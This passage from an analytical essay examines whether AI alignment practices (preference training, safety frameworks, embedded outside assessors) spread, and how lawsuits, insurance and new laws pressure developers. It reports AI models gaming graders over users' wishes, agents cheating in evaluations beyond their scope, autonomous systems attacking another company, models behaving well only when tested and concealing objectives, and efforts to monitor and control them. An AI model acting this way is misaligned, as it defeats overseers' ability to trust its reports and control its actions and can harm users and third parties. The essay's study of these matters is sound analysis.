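The method also took little computing and labor, and companies adopted it without a law requiring them to. According to the InstructGPT paper, the extra training for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, plus the work of about 40 contractors. The model got worse at some standard tests, such as translation, which the paper called an "alignment tax", but mixing ordinary text back into the training recovered most of the loss.

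But the method has not eliminated flattery, and it works poorly where raters can't judge the answer. More training can make this worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the broader family of methods that trains a model on scores. As that training continued, models could increasingly favour the grader's apparent preferences over users' instructions, and even over the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders.

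### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and responding to them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon. The developer tests its models against the thresholds and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. In many frameworks, the developer also promises to stop if the safeguards aren't ready.

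METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company published one that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, or 60% of the 20 companies. The count had not grown since about March 2025, some 18 months after the first framework, when the same 12 companies had all published at least a draft.

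A framework takes little effort to write and may take little effort to follow until a model reaches a threshold. After that, it could delay a release by months. All 12 frameworks include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Only nine give conditions for halting a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to test models at their full ability. Some wording is also loose. For example, xAI's framework describes procedures that the company "may utilize".

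Government pressure and the example set by rivals probably explain most of this spread, and some laws now require frameworks. Customers had little influence, although a reputation for being careful may help a company sell to banks or governments.

### How good the frameworks are

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest comparison of developers' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of far more capable systems.

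| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Four companies' overall grades had fallen since the previous edition, in winter 2025, and only Meta's had risen. The institute recommended that Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral each publish a full framework. Z.ai and Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish one.

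I would not put much weight on small differences between these grades.

The reviewers worked mostly from what companies publish, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, so a secretive company may score worse than its practices deserve. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that the reviewers agreed or that they gave a mixture of Bs and Ds. Z.ai and Alibaba had not published frameworks but got a D- for them, largely because of Chinese regulation. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The index is a reasonable guide to what companies have disclosed and promised, but a poor one to how likely their models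 are to cause harm.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. It calls Anthropic's change a "walk-back".

The change seems to be real. In December 2025, METR listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy among the eight policies with conditions for halting development. Anthropic has since moved to version 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the new policy was necessary for flexibility.

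Amodei argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays among the leaders. A company that paused alone might hand the lead to a less careful rival. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A pledge to stop only if everyone else stops also does little when one company sees a danger and the others carry on, which is when people would most want it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

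An AI developer can relax its own framework by publishing a new version, whereas carmakers in the 1970s had to persuade a regulator to delay the airbag deadline. Anthropic took on other duties in 2026, when it began issuing long risk reports and having outsiders review them. These duties are easier to check than a promise about a future emergency, but they don't oblige the company to stop.

### Assessors inside the companies

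Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Apollo does external testing itself, so it has an interest in the answer, but it has a good example. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before outsiders would have tested a finished model.

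In September Amodei promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

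A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a narrower job. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

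OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen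 the relationships.

These arrangements take up staff time at the companies and risk leaks and embarrassing findings. The arrangements followed an alarming incident and a rival's promise, much as anesthesiologists wrote their standards after a television exposé and a run of expensive lawsuits. Within about two months of the promises, two companies had assessors in place or under contract.

### What METR found at Anthropic

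METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it had desks at the company. Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by the security blogger at ai.rud.is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken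 as models improve.

That review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. The next review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went deeper, and its assessors saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing. Assessors with more access see more trade secrets, so their conclusions may be better founded, but readers have to take more of them on trust.

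Access also let METR question how Anthropic applied its own framework. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without outside access, a developer largely decides for itself whether its models have crossed such a threshold.

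*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of them, which would be a concern in a financial audit. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it free use of their models. These ties have not stopped METR from publishing criticism of Anthropic. Gyges's objection that METR lacks power over Anthropic is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end their arrangement at any time and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

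### Adoption and results

A developer can adopt a safeguard and still fail to apply it, as hospitals did when staff ticked a checklist without doing the checks. The August risk report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap involving chemical and biological weapons. The company took eleven months to notice it.

Testing how models behave is a more direct check than reading their developers' policies. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has measured how often AI agents cheat in its evaluations by going outside their assigned scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. It did not prompt any model to cheat. A language model reviewed each agent's reasoning and actions, and the institute treats the results as minimum estimates because this monitor can miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency,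 had people check each case of successful cheating that its tool found, such as an agent using information it was not meant to have. It still warns that its counts reflect what the tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. If a monitor misses more of one model's cheating than another's, the models could also be ranked in the wrong order.

Even an accurately measured difference in cheating rates would not show which methods a developer had used. Suppose one company's two models cheat in 5% and 50% of runs. The same safety framework covers both models, so it cannot explain the gap. Such frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, so there may be no reason to expect them to affect cheating. The company may have trained the models differently, or one may be less capable, since an agent that struggles with a task has more reason to cheat. A model may also behave better because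 it recognises that it is being tested, in which case a low score would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

A developer could measure a method's effect by training two copies of the same model, one with the method and one without, and giving both the same tests. Comparing finished products from different companies is less informative, like comparing death rates at hospitals that differ in their patients, staff and equipment.

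### Do practices that help the product spread further?

In these three examples they do.

| Practice | Who uses it | How fast it spread | Main cost | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Nearly all leading developers | About two years | Raters and some computing | A better product |
| Safety frameworks | 12 developers as of December 2025 | About 18 months to reach 12 | Possible delays | Governments and rivals |
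| Embedded assessors | Anthropic and OpenAI | About two months to reach two | Staff time, secrecy, embarrassment | An incident, rivals and an accord |

It is too early to judge the assessors. Safety frameworks are a better comparison because they have existed for nearly as long as preference-trained chatbots. Their adoption shows that a practice can spread without improving the product, though the parts that demand little of developers have lasted better than the promise to pause. Similarly, when the 1984 rule let carmakers choose between automatic belts and airbags, most chose the belts because they cost less.

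Amodei says Anthropic adopted strong filters against biological weapons after worrying results in its own trials, even though the filters hurt the company commercially. This is the company's account of its own motives, but the filters sometimes block legitimate scientists, so they are hard to explain as a way to please customers.

Three examples chosen for their prominence cannot establish a rule, and these differ in more than their value to customers. Anyone could see within minutes that preference training made a chatbot more helpful, but nobody has shown that a framework or an embedded assessor prevents harm. Developers may have favored preference training because it was profitable or because the evidence for it was better. Telling these explanations apart would require an expensive method that clearly made models safer but did nothing for customers, and none of the three practices fits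 that description.

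## Do liability, insurance and law push AI developers as they pushed doctors and carmakers?

An expensive method that did nothing for customers would probably spread only if someone outside the companies pushed for it. In late 2026, AI developers face many lawsuits, mostly over harm to individual chatbot users, and a few new laws. The laws require developers to disclose how they handle severe risks but let them choose their methods. Insurers encouraged anesthesiologists to adopt safety practices by offering cheaper premiums, but they have mostly tried to avoid covering AI risk.

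### What a claimant has to prove

In an American negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused an injury. Courts sometimes judge carelessness with a rule that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947:

careless if: cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of harm

Under this rule, a developer would be careless to skip a $100 million precaution that would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. But the developer pays only if the accident happens, somebody can trace it to the missing precaution, and the company has enough money. A company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, even if it causes $500 billion of damage.

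Claimants can also sue under product liability, where they must show that a defect caused the harm but usually don't have to prove carelessness. The defect can lie in the design or in a missing warning. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint filed in San Francisco in 2026, relies on both kinds of defect as well as on negligence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, argue that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

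Developers can argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech rather than a product. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that the label matters because a large and strict body of law applies to products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company settled in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

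### The suits so far

OpenAI faces the most suits over chatbot harm. A California court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination involve deaths, including those of two teenagers.

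In April a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge based the ruling on how much the case overlapped with those in the state courts, and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, four months after Florida filed a similar suit (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. They also cite an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, and Iowa's suit includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests such agents. That count is the closest to alignment because it concerns systems that act against people's intentions.

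None of these suits seems to have produced a verdict yet, and causation will be hard to prove in some of them. One claimant says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But a chatbot usually leaves a transcript, which gives claimants an advantage over patients who caught infections in hospital.

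Companies have changed their products without waiting for a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Raine's parents sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that November. Politicians and reporters were also pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone.

The largest sums have concerned matters other than alignment. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) mentions a Florida jury that held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million, and the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a copyright suit. A settlement that large gives developers a strong reason to be careful about where they get their training data, but it doesn't give them a reason to align their models.

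### Is there a standard of care for AI?

No court seems to have treated an AI industry safety practice as the standard of care. The anesthesiologists made it easy for courts to treat their practices that way by writing one short set of rules and calling them standards. AI developers have a dozen different safety frameworks, which deal mostly with catastrophes and so are of little use to a court in a case about a teenager's suicide.

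Claimants have other ways to show carelessness. Four of the eight cases described in the request for coordination rely partly on negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. A court can also find that a whole industry has been careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

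A claimant could use the same argument against developers that had all ignored a good alignment method. The claimant would still have to show that the method was available and would have prevented the injury. That would be much easier once one developer had used the method successfully. Liability might therefore help a method spread to other companies after the first has adopted it, but it gives the first company much less reason to try it.

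### How insurers price a risk

An insurer sets a premium by multiplying the chance of a claim by its likely size, then adding something for expenses and uncertainty. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $200,000 claim. It should expect about 100 claims a year costing $20 million, or $2,000 per business, and the number of claims will rarely fall outside 80 to 120. If half the businesses follow a safety standard and have only 25 of the 100 claims, the insurer can be fairly sure that those businesses are safer and charge them less.

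A rare catastrophe gives it nothing to count. Take an accident that would cost $100 billion. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the fair premium before expenses is $1 billion, and if the chance is 1 in 1,000, it is $100 million. Ten years without an accident would do little to settle which is right:

chance of ten clean years at 1 in 100: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

chance of ten clean years at 1 in 1,000: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%

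The insurer also needs to have $100 billion. It can't spread the risk by covering more customers if they all use the same model, because one flaw could hurt them all at once.

Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Insurance for smaller losses is also limited. Insurance Journal (2025) relays a report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower. The higher figure is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. OpenAI has considered insuring itself with investors' money. A company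 that insures itself keeps the full incentive to avoid losses, but no outside insurer inspects its work.

### Exclusions and a new kind of policy

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published forms that exclude generative AI from business policies. The broadest of the three main forms removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI, as Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The second excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third excludes injury and damage from products and finished work.

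*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state filings by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 in force. The count comes from a company that sells insurance. One insurer can file the same form in many states, so the total doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. A lawyer told Jergler that this might not be known until policies came up for renewal.

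These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, such as a builder who prepares estimates with it. They could still put indirect pressure on developers if customers who have lost their cover demand that the developer pay for any damage. Sellers reports that Anthropic has already given some uncapped indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). But customers and developers may also blame each other. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that developers will argue that customers set up their agents wrongly.

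While some insurers are retreating from AI, others in Britain have begun to state explicitly that their policies cover it, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

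The closest equivalent to the anesthesiologists' discount is AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents from the startup AIUC. Kvist, an AIUC founder, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require companies to take certain steps to get certified. The voice company ElevenLabs got the first policy backed by the standard, which involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. In August 2026, the coding company Lovable received a certificate that included cover from Lloyd's, the London insurance market (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*).

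AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. That gives it a reason to pass customers, although it also loses money if a certified agent leads to a claim. The bigger limitation is that both certificates cover products built for business customers, and neither gives a company such as OpenAI or Google a reason to train its most advanced models differently.

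Insurers may do more later. EconoFact compares AI with cyberattacks, for which insurers also lacked data at first but later offered better cover and advice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research group GovAI, gives a less hopeful near-term outlook, arguing that AI agents are becoming harder to insure because their abilities are growing faster than their reliability.

### What the new laws require

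Three laws apply, or soon will, to the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

| Rules | What developers must disclose | What they must do | Largest fine |
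|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | Follow their own framework and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours | Follow their own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| EU code, safety chapter | A framework, model reports and serious incidents, mostly to regulators | Assess and reduce severe risks, usually with outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

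None of these rules requires a particular alignment method. The two American laws mainly require disclosure. They also require a company to follow its published framework, but the company writes that framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later replaced that version with one much closer to California's law.

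The European code requires more of companies that sign its safety chapter. They have to decide what level of risk is acceptable, test their models against that level and hold a model back if its risk is too high, though they choose the safeguards and do much of the judging themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

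Regulators have had little time to enforce these rules. New York's law is not yet in force, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026. Neither the Commission nor California seems to have fined anyone under the rules so far. Anthropic took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), so California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 16 minutes of its revenue. The European rule allows much larger fines, up to $900 million for a company with $30 billion in annual turnover.

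### Washington and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress has not passed a general safety law for advanced AI. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. A bill would still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Trump has opposed strict state rules, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance today might reasonably expect either stricter or weaker rules, much as carmakers could after the first airbag deadline was delayed.

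The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act without a new law because it already has power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The subpoenas are demands for evidence and don't show that either company broke the law.

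The FTC and the state attorneys general can most easily punish a company for overstating how safe its product is. Bernard and Hendrix list OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research among the evidence in the states' suits. The risk of punishment should make companies more honest, but it may also lead them to promise less. Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral commitment to pause before the FTC's inquiry became public, and its lawyers would now have another reason to advise against making a new one.

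### Do buyers and staff ask for safer models?

Business customers seem to want reassurance. Lovable aimed its certificate at the departments that approve large companies' purchases, and AIUC's business assumes that such buyers will pay for evidence of safety. But these buyers are asking whether an agent will leak data or make costly mistakes. They have little reason to ask whether the model behind it might escape its developer's control, and no good way to check the answer.

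Customers also want new models quickly. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it may delay or withhold a model if testing shows the model needs more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships.

The American government, potentially one of the largest buyers, has penalised a developer for restricting how its models are used. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is fighting that label in court. Its Claude app then topped Apple's American download chart, so some consumers evidently approved of its stance. But supporting a company's position on war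 and surveillance is different from choosing a better-aligned model.

Employees may have more power than customers, because developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned, and he was back within days. But the staff used their power to restore a chief executive whom the board had said it could not rely on to be candid.

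Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think training should stop. The companies said they might slow down, but it isn't yet clear that they have done so because of their staff. Many employees also own shares, so a long delay could cost them a lot of money. California's whistleblower protections help a worried employee report a danger, but the company still decides what to do with the model.

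### Would a mandate fix the wrong method in place?

The usual objection to requiring an alignment method now is that nobody knows which one will work on future models. A law requiring RLHF in 2023 would have supported a method that can teach models to flatter users. Legislators are slow to repeal laws, and companies that had paid for the required method would have less reason to look for another. Rules can also produce paperwork without improving safety. In Ontario, hospitals reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist, but deaths barely changed. An AI developer can likewise publish a long safety framework without becoming more careful.

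Supporters of regulation can reply that a law need not name a method. A performance rule sets the result a product must achieve and lets the company decide how to achieve it. For example, regulators could allow a model's release only if it almost never tried to disable its monitors in an agreed set of tests.

This answers part of the objection, but the test still has to measure the right thing. The airbag rule was a performance rule, and carmakers passed its crash test by fitting airbags powerful enough to kill children. A poor test could do more damage with AI, because a model may detect the test and behave well only during it. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

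Disclosure is a sensible place to start because reports of incidents and test results could show regulators which measures predict trouble outside the laboratory. California's law already provides for yearly advice on updating its definitions. But unless legislators act on what they learn, companies will go on describing their methods without having to use better ones.

### Which pressure is closest to its earlier strength?

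Of the three, liability is the closest parallel. OpenAI's position resembles that of anesthesiologists in about 1982, who had expensive claims and bad publicity but no written standard. Lawsuits already seem to affect how developers treat teenagers and people in distress, and they may come to affect how developers control agents if courts accept claims like Iowa's. They put much less pressure on developers to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, because nobody can sue over it yet and the company could not pay for the worst of the damage.

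The law puts less pressure on AI developers than it put on carmakers in the late 1980s. The 1984 rule set yearly targets that anyone could check by counting cars. No AI law sets a comparable requirement, although Europe has fines large enough to enforce one. Staff could have a great deal of influence but have not yet clearly changed a decision about safety, and most customers are asking for things other than safety. Insurance is the weakest pressure on the leading developers. Insurers in the 1980s could learn from years of anesthesia claims, but today's insurers have very few AI claims and none from the kind of accident that alignment methods are mainly meant to prevent.
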